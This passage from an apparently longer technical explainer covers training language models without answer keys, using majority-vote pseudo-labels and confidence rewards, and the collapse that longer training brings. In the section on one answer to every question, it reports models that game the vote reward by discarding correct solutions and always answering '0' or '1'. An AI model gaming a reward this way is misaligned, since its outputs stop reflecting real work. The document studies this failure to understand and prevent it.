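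STaR needs an answer key, although people sometimes cite it as a method that doesn't. Both the filter in step 2 and the hint in step 3 depend on knowing the right answer to every training question. STaR doesn't check the reasoning, and Zelikman and colleagues found cases where the model chose the right option but gave no real argument for it. The model would state that the answer must have some property mentioned in the question, assert that one option has this property, and conclude that this option is correct.

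This matters most when a guess often succeeds. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of questions and guesses on the rest. If the answer can be any number, almost no guess passes the filter. On 100 questions with five options each, 20 soundly reasoned answers and 16 lucky guesses pass, so 44% of the reasoning that STaR keeps is unsound. With two options, 40 lucky guesses pass and the share rises to 67%. Zelikman and colleagues describe yes-or-no decisions as a weak point of the method and leave the question of how to filter out bad reasoning there as an open problem.

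Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. Fine-tuning only on reasoning that led to the right choice, as in STaR, gave 67.4% accuracy, about the same as without training. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to the right choice over reasoning that led to the wrong one. Lucky guesses may explain why the first method didn't help, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the second method also gave the model a different kind of feedback.

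Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR's filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For questions without an answer key, they suggest sampling several answers to each and treating the most common one as correct.

### Voting when the model answers

That suggestion came from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, doesn't train the model at all. It samples many lines of reasoning for the same question, discards everything except the final answers, and returns the most common one:

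chosen answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. In the restaurant question, two samples might correctly reach $108, while a third takes the tip on the main courses only, forgets to add the starter, and reaches $96. The vote picks $108.

The method assumes that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, it raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It also raised the accuracy of UL2-20B, a much weaker model, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

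Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. After adjusting for length, this gave 74.1%, almost the same as a plain vote. The model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all of its answers, so the weights added little information beyond how often each answer came up.

### Training on the majority answer

Voting over 40 samples takes about 40 times as much computation as generating a single answer, and it does not improve the model. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used the vote to produce training data. PaLM-540B wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on every solution that reached the most common answer. That answer served as a pseudo-label, replacing the known answer in STaR's filter.

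Training raised single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly matching the 74.4% that majority voting achieved before training. With majority voting, the trained model reached 82.1%. Much of the single-answer gain depended on training with written reasoning steps, since a version trained without them reached only 61.6%.

Wrong majority answers did limited damage here because they tended to have few votes. Huang and colleagues found that the more solutions agreed on an answer, the more likely it was to be right. Doubtful answers also count for less in training, because an answer with 30 of 32 votes contributes 30 solutions to the training set, while one with 6 votes contributes only 6.

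The researchers also tried the method on new questions that the model wrote starting from ten real GSM8K questions, keeping those on which its answers largely agreed. Training on these raised single-answer accuracy to 66.2%, a gain more than half as large as the one from the real questions.

Fine-tuning on majority answers shows the model only what to imitate. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO), also show it what to avoid. For each question, the model writes k solutions, usually eight. ScPO pairs a solution that has the most common answer, y⁺, with one that has the least common answer, y⁻, and trains the model to prefer the first. Each pair has a weight

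w = (votes for y⁺ − votes for y⁻) / k

so a pair with six votes against one gets a weight of 5/8, or 0.625. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

−w · log σ(β · [log(M(y⁺)/M₀(y⁺)) − log(M(y⁻)/M₀(y⁻))]) − (αw/|y⁺|) · log M(y⁺)

M is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a solution, and M₀ is that probability before the current round. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, |y⁺| is the length of the preferred solution, and α and β are constants. The first part shrinks as the model shifts probability from the uncommon answer to the common one, and the second shrinks as the preferred solution itself becomes more likely.

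Two rounds of ScPO raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.17% to 63.91%. A comparable method that built its pairs from the true answers reached 64.29%, so the answer key added only 0.38 percentage points. Prasad and colleagues also ran Huang and colleagues' method on the same model, and it reached 56.71%. Most of the 6,500 problems in ScPO's second round were new and written by a model, so the result is directly relevant to generated tasks.

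Prasad and colleagues used a question only if the winning answer had enough votes. They tested several thresholds on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where the model started at 14.46%.

| Minimum share of votes | Training pairs | Lead in accuracy of preferred over rejected solutions | Model's accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.44% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.34% |
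| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.36% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.76% |

A stricter threshold makes the pseudo-labels more reliable but leaves fewer questions, and it mostly removes those that are hard for the model. At 70%, training barely helped, probably because too little data was left.

### The vote as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), brought the vote into reinforcement learning. The reward is

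R(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

For each question, the model samples 64 answers. A majority vote over all 64 determines the pseudo-label, and GRPO then trains the model on 32 of them. The vote is repeated each time a question comes up again in training, so the pseudo-labels can improve along with the model.

Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, without the answers, to find out how far a model could adapt to questions that nobody had answered for it. This would not be a fair way to measure general ability. They trained separately on three maths benchmarks and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

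| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 → 40.2 | 4.6 → 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 → 68.1 | 23.3 → 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 → 27.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained the Qwen model on MATH-500 questions, rewarding the majority answer improved its results almost as much as rewarding the true answer. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so the model wasn't just memorising its own majority answers.

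More surprisingly, the trained model's single answers beat the original model's majority vote. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model ended more than 20 points above its original vote. With a fixed set of majority answers, as in one round of Huang and colleagues' method, the original vote's accuracy should be roughly the limit. TTRL can exceed it because the majority answers improve as the model does. On AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, but most of the individual rewards were still correct because the wrong answers were so scattered.

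Part of the gain probably has little to do with reasoning. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained the smaller Qwen model on each one separately. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 22.3% on the hardest. Because it did so badly on both, difficulty was very unlikely to have been the main problem. Training raised accuracy to 71.2% on the easiest level but only 39.2% on the hardest. Answers to the easiest problems also shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens (short chunks of text) to 624, so the model may have learned in large part to stop rambling and state its answer.

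These results come from fairly short training runs on small sets of questions. He et al. found that with longer training, accuracy under such rewards first rises and then falls.

### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 15 votes, the majority is right if at least eight are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(15, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ʲ, for j from 8 to 15

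where C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the 15 votes.

| Chance that one vote is right | Majority of 15 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |

Voting makes a model more reliable on questions it usually answers correctly, but on questions it usually gets wrong, more votes make a wrong answer more likely to win.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways a majority vote can be wrong. The sample may be unlucky, so that its majority differs from the answer the model gives most often in the long run. Or the model's most frequent answer may be wrong. They prove that, when there are only two possible answers, drawing more samples makes the first error exponentially rarer but does not reduce the second. They also point out that detecting the second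 error generally requires outside evidence.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread thinly, for example over seven numbers with 10% each, the right answer still wins if there are enough votes. This explains how voting could help UL2-20B when it was right only 4.1% of the time. It may also help explain why TTRL achieved so little on GPQA. When a question has only a few options, the wrong votes are split among fewer answers, so one wrong answer can easily get the most votes. Many GPQA questions also require facts that voting can't supply if the model doesn't know them.

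### Samples from one model are not independent opinions

Putting a model's average accuracy into the formula for independent votes gives an unreliable result. All the samples come from the same model, so a misreading that spoils one is likely to spoil others.

Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers and is right 60% of the time on average. If it had a 60% chance on every question, a majority vote over 15 sampled answers would raise its accuracy to 79%. If it instead had a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, the vote would be right almost every time on the first half but only 5% of the time on the second, so overall accuracy would fall from 60% to about 52%.

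A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) expresses the effect of shared errors. If N votes are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two votes, the variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the votes are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance for 15 votes is about the same as for four independent votes, and adding more votes never brings it below the variance for five independent votes.

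Even votes from different models are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families voted on how pairs of statements were related. The majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent votes would have been, and not meaningfully more accurate than the best single model. Samples from one model presumably share even more of their errors.

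### A group of 16 with a wrong majority

Suppose a model samples 16 rollouts for a question. Ten give the wrong answer A, five give the right answer B, and one gives another wrong answer, C. Under the majority-vote reward, the ten A rollouts get 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 10/16, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives each A rollout an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77. With the true reward, only the five B rollouts get 1, so the mean is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.464.

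| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 10 | +0.77 | −0.67 |
| B (right) | 5 | −1.29 | +1.48 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.67 |

The vote reverses the direction of training for 15 of the 16 rollouts. It makes the wrong answer A more likely and the right answer B less likely. Only C, which is also wrong, is correctly made less likely. The next time the model is trained on this question, A will probably win the vote by a larger margin. The overall harm also depends on the other questions in the same update.

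From this same group, STaR would use the answer key to keep only the reasoning that led to B. Huang and colleagues' method would add all ten A solutions to the training set. ScPO would pair an A solution with the C solution, because C is the least common answer, and give the pair a weight of 9/16. It would therefore teach the model a wrong answer too, but it wouldn't directly lower the probability of the right one, because B isn't in the pair.

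A threshold would not necessarily help. Answer A has 62.5% of the votes, more than the 50% that ScPO required in its first round of maths training. A 70% threshold would exclude this question, but also many on which the majority was right.

### Answers that a program cannot match

All of these votes need a program to find the final answer in each solution and decide whether two answers match. This is easy when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice option. Wang, Wei and colleagues noted from the start that self-consistency applies only to questions with a fixed set of answers, and that open-ended text would need some other measure of agreement.

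Longer answers are already harder to match. Prasad and colleagues tried ScPO on logic puzzles whose answer is a whole table, and two solutions counted as the same only if the tables matched exactly. Matches were so rare that the team raised the number of samples from eight to 16 and, in the first round, accepted an answer with as few as two votes. ScPO still raised the share of puzzles solved from 11.6% to 18.1%.

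Programs are also hard to match as text, because there are many ways to write the same function. But a developer can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs, as ExeCRE does.

Nothing similar exists for an explanation or a summary. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. With eight responses per question, this worked about as well as an exact count where they could compare the two. On GSM8K, it scored 90.2%, against 90.4% for the exact count. It also raised one model's share of truthful answers to the open-ended questions in TruthfulQA from 62.1% to 67.7%. But accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 responses, perhaps because the model miscounted. The method also selects only one response, whereas GRPO needs a reward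 for every rollout.

Semantic clustering provides one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, group answers by meaning and reward each according to the size of its group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "the price fell by half" would match "it now costs 50% less". A small language model can make this comparison, and for maths a few fixed text rules are enough. The reward for answer i is

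rᵢ = (number of answers in the same group) / (number of answers sampled)

If all 16 answers are worded differently, an exact-match vote has no majority to reward, but clustering by meaning may still group ten of them together.

The reward is also graded, unlike the all-or-nothing vote. In the group with answers A, B and C, the rewards would be 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, and the advantages about +0.73, −0.99 and −2.38. The right answer, B, still becomes less likely, but each B rollout gets a smaller penalty than under the vote, and the single C rollout gets the largest.

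To avoid training on unreliable groups, Zhang and colleagues measure how scattered the answers are with the semantic entropy

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. H is 0 if all the answers agree and reaches its maximum if no two do. They skip questions with a very high H, where the largest group is probably unreliable, and those with a very low H, where more training could make the model overconfident. The example has an H of 0.83 on a scale that runs to 2.77 for 16 answers, so a filter for moderate disagreement could easily let it through.

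Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics without using the answers. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%. In a separate experiment with maths questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. The researchers attribute the gains to the model choosing more consistently among ways of reasoning it had already learned, rather than to new skills. The small model that groups the answers can't correct a mistake they share, because it judges only whether two answers mean the same thing.

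## Why rewarding agreement works at first and then fails

For the first few hundred steps, training on majority votes can improve a model about as much as training on true answers. Longer training usually leads to what researchers call collapse, where accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero, while the reward stays high or rises.

### What one update does to the majority answer

He and colleagues analyse training that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

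Suppose the model gives the majority answer with probability p, and an update changes this to q. Answers that match the majority earn 1 and all others earn 0, so the average reward is q. The best update is the q that maximises

q − β · [q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of the majority answer, so the best update multiplies these odds by a constant, which is about 2.72 when the penalty weight is 1. If the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.40, three updates raise it to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The numbers are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because probability gathers on an answer that the model already favoured.

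The repeated growth depends on the derivation taking the current model as the new reference at every update. If the reference were always the starting model, a penalty weight of 1 would hold the share at 0.64, because the odds could never exceed 2.72 times their original value. But penalty weights are usually far smaller than 1. At 0.001, a common setting, the odds could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. He and colleagues used no penalty in their main experiments.

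### Whether the share must reach 100%

He et al. prove that the majority answer's share converges to 100% under two assumptions. The first is that the majority answer stays the same throughout training. The second, in the theorem's main statement, is only that its share rises with every update.

A rising share is not enough. Real updates go only part of the way to the best q, and the share could go from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each increase half the size of the last. It would rise forever without passing 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption that rules this out. It writes each update as

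new share = p + η · (q − p)

where η is the fraction of the full distance that the update covers, and requires η to stay above some fixed minimum. In the counterexample, η shrinks towards zero.

With this minimum, the share does converge to 100%. Once it is close, each update multiplies the remaining probability by at most about

1 − η_min · (1 − e^(−1/β))

With a penalty weight of 1, each full update leaves 37% of the remainder, the rate the theorem gives. An update that covers only a tenth of the distance leaves 94%, so convergence is much slower.

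He et al. checked the assumptions by training on four maths problems separately for 50 steps. The majority answer never changed, and its share ended between 98.5% and 99.8%. But they used 1,024 rollouts for this test and only eight in their ordinary runs. The four majority answers started with probabilities between 7% and 15%, and an answer with a 7% probability would be missing from more than half of all groups of eight. In an ordinary run, the vote might therefore reward a different answer each time, and chance would help decide which one wins.

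### Why accuracy rises first

Sharpening helps when the most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven of ten questions and 20% of the time on the other three, where most of its attempts give the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is then 48%. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has not learned to solve anything new. It now gives in one attempt the answer that a vote would have picked. On the seven questions where the majority is right, the vote gives the same rewards as an answer key, which explains why the two kinds of training can look alike at first.

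To see whether such training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 25 maths problems, one at a time. They rewarded the model's confidence in its own text instead of a vote, but their theory predicts sharpening for both rewards. On 22 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. On two, the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one, from right to wrong.

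However, sharpening each question separately can't explain a collapse. In the example with ten questions, accuracy would reach 70% and stay there. It could fall somewhat if many questions had a wrong majority, but it would approach zero only if nearly all of them did. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question also changes the answers to others. Sharing parameters can help, and is probably partly why the models that Zuo and colleagues trained ended up more accurate than their own original votes, but it also makes a much worse outcome possible.

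### The rise and the fall

He et al. trained the same small model on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition maths problems. One run rewarded correct answers and another rewarded the majority answer. On three sets of competition problems outside the training data, the model trained on the majority vote at first did as well as the one trained on correct answers, or better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on those problems fell. Reward accuracy, which is how often the vote reward matches the reward based on correct answers, also fell.

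They then tried to fix the problem by varying the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty weight and the number of rollouts. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, collapse still occurred at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. Collapse came sooner with 32 rollouts per question, even though more rollouts should make the vote more reliable.

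In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had already found this pattern with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on three sets of maths problems and tested it on others. With each training set, training on votes roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak. On two of the sets, it matched the best accuracy from training on the true reward, although one of these runs collapsed when it continued beyond two passes through the data. On the third set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on the true reward eventually achieved, and then fell sharply.

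Just as accuracy fell, the vote reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Developers can track both numbers without an answer key, so a sudden jump in both is a useful warning.

### One answer to every question

The vote compares an answer only with other answers to the same question. If a model answers "1" to everything, its rollouts always agree and all earn the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is therefore optimal under the vote and may be easier to learn than mathematics. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, their model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

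The text before the answer can also remain sensible. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846 it was producing solutions like these:

| Question | Result in the model's reasoning | Final answer | Vote reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much sucrose must be added to 100 g of water to reach a given concentration? | 68.4 g, which is right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
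| What is the top speed of a wheel with driving torque τ₀ and friction kω? | τ₀/k, which is right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model could still solve both problems, but it had learned to discard the solution and write 0 because all its rollouts would agree on that answer.

This may start with hard questions. When a model can't work out the answer, its guesses are scattered, and a common number such as 0 or 1 can win with a few votes. The update then makes that number slightly more likely on other questions too, so it wins more votes there. This would fit Shafayat and colleagues' observation that collapse came earlier on the difficult DAPO problems than on easier ones.

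### The last rollout that disagrees

GRPO adds to the pressure, because it penalises a dissenting answer more heavily the fewer dissenters there are. If p is now the share of rollouts that give the majority answer, the advantages are

- √((1 − p)/p) for each rollout that agrees with the majority
- −√(p/(1 − p)) for each one that disagrees

| Rollouts that agree | Advantage of each supporter | Advantage of each dissenter |
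|---|---|---|
| 10 of 16 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 13 of 16 | +0.48 | −2.08 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | – |

When 15 of 16 rollouts agree, the mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The rollout that disagrees gets a normalized reward of −3.87, equal in magnitude to the other 15 combined. Once all 16 agree, the question produces no further update, so a wrong answer they all share persists unless training on other questions happens to change it.

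Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty larger but doesn't cause the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues' model also collapsed, under a different algorithm that doesn't divide by it. That algorithm subtracts the average of the other rollouts' rewards from each reward, so a single rollout that disagreed with the rest would get −1 and each of the others about +0.07.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, try to reduce the pressure towards agreement by making smaller updates on questions that draw very few different answers. They also give confident rollouts more weight in the vote. Together, the changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three maths benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 53.3%. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) address the problem more directly in *JURY-RL* by rewarding a majority answer only after a proof checker has verified it.

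### When training stays stable

The number of training problems strongly affects whether the model collapses. He et al. trained on random samples of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while every set of 512 or more led to collapse. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and those on 512 always did.

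Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives a unanimous answer to every question, so the advantages become zero and training effectively stops. On a large set, the rollouts still disagree on some questions, so training keeps pushing the model towards one answer that it can give to every question. Another explanation, from He and colleagues, is that a model can fit a few dozen questions with small, local changes that leave its general behaviour alone. Their measurements are compatible with both explanations. On 32 problems, the vote reward approached 1 and the model ended at a KL divergence of only 0.057 from its starting point, about half as far as with 512 problems.

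This helps explain why Zuo and colleagues got good results in experiments with small sets of test questions. But stable training can still settle on wrong answers. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. With votes as the reward, the share of rollouts that agreed rose much faster than with true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with votes, compared with 62.7% with true answers. The 62.7% is an upper limit rather than a fair target, because a model that trains on the answers to its test questions can memorise them.

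Difficulty matters as well as size. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, still more than 5,000 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes through the data. Accuracy on other problems came close to what training on the full set with true rewards achieved. They could select the easy problems without an answer key by keeping those on which the model's answers agreed most. The vote reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model had little left to gain by exploiting it. They caution that collapse could still occur with more training.

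Another option is to take the vote once, before training, and keep those answers as fixed pseudo-labels. A model that answers "1" to everything then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, fixed labels made training much more stable and worked about as well as repeating the vote. Training on fixed labels can still fail. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single batch of old rollouts and their original votes, and accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero.

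If correct answers are available for some problems, the simplest protection is to stop training when accuracy on those problems peaks. Shafayat and colleagues did this with 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, which they held out of training. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step.

Collapse is likely when a model keeps generating new questions for itself, especially if the questions get harder during training.

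### Using collapse to compare models

Some models train for much longer than others under the same reward before collapsing. To measure this, He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training on majority votes. They suggest that a model whose common answers tend to be right can withstand sharpening for longer and should also gain more from ordinary training with true rewards.

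Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true rewards. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in one attempt with its success rate in 256. A developer can use the collapse step to choose a model before a full training run. With settings that speed up collapse, testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with true rewards.

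Much of the correlation may come from the gap between two clusters of models. Three models collapsed after 14, 19 and 22 steps, and the other four after 112, 128, 172 and 195. He and colleagues also say that the method needs no true answers, which is true only of the training. They define the collapse step using reward accuracy, which compares the vote reward with the true reward, so measuring it requires an answer key for at least a sample of the questions.

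Rahman and colleagues also found that the starting model matters. They trained several models on about 1,000 problems with a majority-vote reward, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, kept its gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

Further training can prepare a weak model to benefit from voting. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on written solutions with full reasoning. Voting then improved the model on maths benchmarks, whereas it had brought no meaningful gain to the standard instruction-tuned version. The same preparation without the written reasoning did not work. The solutions came from a dataset whose answers had already passed a check, so this method still needs reliable answers, but at an earlier stage.

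### Rewarding confidence instead of votes

A developer can also skip the vote and reward the model for being confident. This doesn't require a program to extract and compare final answers, so it can be used on any kind of text. The table lists four such rewards and the failures He and colleagues saw when they used them to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths.

| Reward | Formula | Result of longer training |
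|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T) | very short answers |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σ log p_t(y_t) | repetition |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) · Σ H(p_t) | repetition |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | gradual decline |

T is the number of tokens in the text, y_t is the token at position t, and p_t(v) is the probability the model assigned to token v at that position. The entropy H(p_t) = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v) is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. U assigns every token the same probability, so self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution is from uniform.

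All four rewards favour what the model already prefers. With the average log-probability, for example, the best update raises the probability ratio of two equally long texts to the power of 1 + 1/(βT). If this power is 2, a text that was 1.5 times as likely as another becomes 2.25 times as likely, and about 5 times after the next update. The ratio grows by a larger factor with each update, whereas the vote multiplies the odds by a constant. He et al. only sketch a proof for such rewards, and their argument doesn't cover self-certainty.

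How training fails depends on the reward formula. Rewarding the probability of the whole text, for example, favours short answers, however incomplete, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003.

Averaging removes this length penalty but rewards the model for adding predictable text. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 have an average log-probability of −0.105. If the model appends another hundred tokens that repeat an earlier phrase, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.058. The repetition adds no information about the question, but it moves the reward almost halfway to its maximum of zero.

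In He and colleagues' runs, self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. The researchers suggest that voting is harder to exploit by manipulating individual tokens because it depends only on final answers. Self-certainty seems less dependable than this result implies. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, it led to collapse in every setting, and the maths model that had done well with voting collapsed after about 200 steps.

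### Confidence rewards on code

Confidence rewards are especially attractive for programming tasks without reliable tests, where votes are hard to count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these rewards on 6,753 programming problems: the three averaged rewards in the table and a fourth that measures the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long chains of reasoning, and compared the rewards with GRPO with real tests.

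On LiveCodeBench, the entropy reward reached 16.6% after 30 steps, higher than the 15.4% GRPO with real tests had reached after 100. But all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

Between steps 10 and 100, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the reward. With real tests it was still about 5,300. All four of these rewards average over the length of the text, which He and colleagues had expected to prevent very short answers. The responses probably shortened because long reasoning contains many points where the model spreads probability over several alternatives, so leaving it out raises the average confidence. The remaining text also became at least 17 times as repetitive by Jin and colleagues' measure, so both failures seen in maths occurred together.

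Part of the early gain may have come from the shorter responses. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens, and at first it often came close to this limit, so some answers were probably cut off. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit in a test after 80 steps, GRPO with real tests solved 17.9% of the problems, compared with 14.7% for the best confidence reward.

The rewards also became less informative as training weakened their correlation with correctness. After 105 steps, the model trained on self-certainty was more confident in both its right and wrong programs, and its confidence was a worse guide to which were right than it was after GRPO with real tests.

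Small training sets protected less against collapse with confidence rewards than with voting. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench, response length still collapsed, though only at around step 70. Size alone might explain this, since 279 lies between the 128 problems that were stable for He and colleagues and the 512 that were not. But the rewards also differ. When all rollouts give the same answer, voting produces no update. The rollouts' confidence scores still differ slightly, and GRPO divides these differences by their equally small standard deviation, which produces advantages of normal size. Training on confidence therefore doesn't stop by itself when the answers agree.

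Jin and colleagues also tried confidence rewards as a first stage before training with real tests. After 50 steps of self-certainty, 40 steps of GRPO brought the model to 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from the start. After 105 steps of self-certainty, GRPO brought it to only 12.0%. They conclude that developers should switch to real tests before collapse begins. Some of the other rewards did less lasting damage. A model trained for 105 steps on the entropy reward recovered to 14.8% and was still improving.

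## When wrong labels mislead training and when they cancel out

A majority vote over a model's answers to a problem adds no new information about that problem, but training on such votes can correct the model's answers to other problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard competition problems, almost none of which appeared in the training set. Before training, the majority of 64 answers was wrong on 66 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Some majorities flip by chance, but two halves of the trained model's answers differed in this way on only 7.3% of problems. Of the 68 majorities that were right before training, 3 turned wrong.

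### Training on almost nothing but wrong answers

He et al. tested an extreme case of this. They picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won the vote with more than 40% of 64 samples, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them with a majority-vote reward. Each vote during training used only eight answers, so one or two pseudo-labels were right in a few early steps. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong. The model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems outside the training data still rose.

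In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, and rewarded confidence. On each of the six, its most confident answer was usually wrong, yet the model went from wrong to right on the two other problems they tested. This is less surprising given that the same kind of training also corrects those two when applied to them directly.

Something in these wrong answers must be useful elsewhere. It might be as simple as finishing a solution and stating a final answer.

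### One update adds up many problems

Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect of a wrong label depends on the other problems in the same update. In their runs, each training step used 256 problems with 16 answers each. Every problem contributes a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter that describes how to make the rewarded answers likelier. The update follows the sum

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B

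where B is the number of problems.

Let G_true be this sum under the true reward and G_vote the sum under the vote. When the majority answer is right, both rewards are identical, so the two sums differ only because of problems with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E

Here E is the part at right angles to the true update. The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the true update that the vote fails to deliver. The length of E divided by the length of G_true is the misdirection, R. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes where the model is heading. The cosine between the two updates combines them:

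cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

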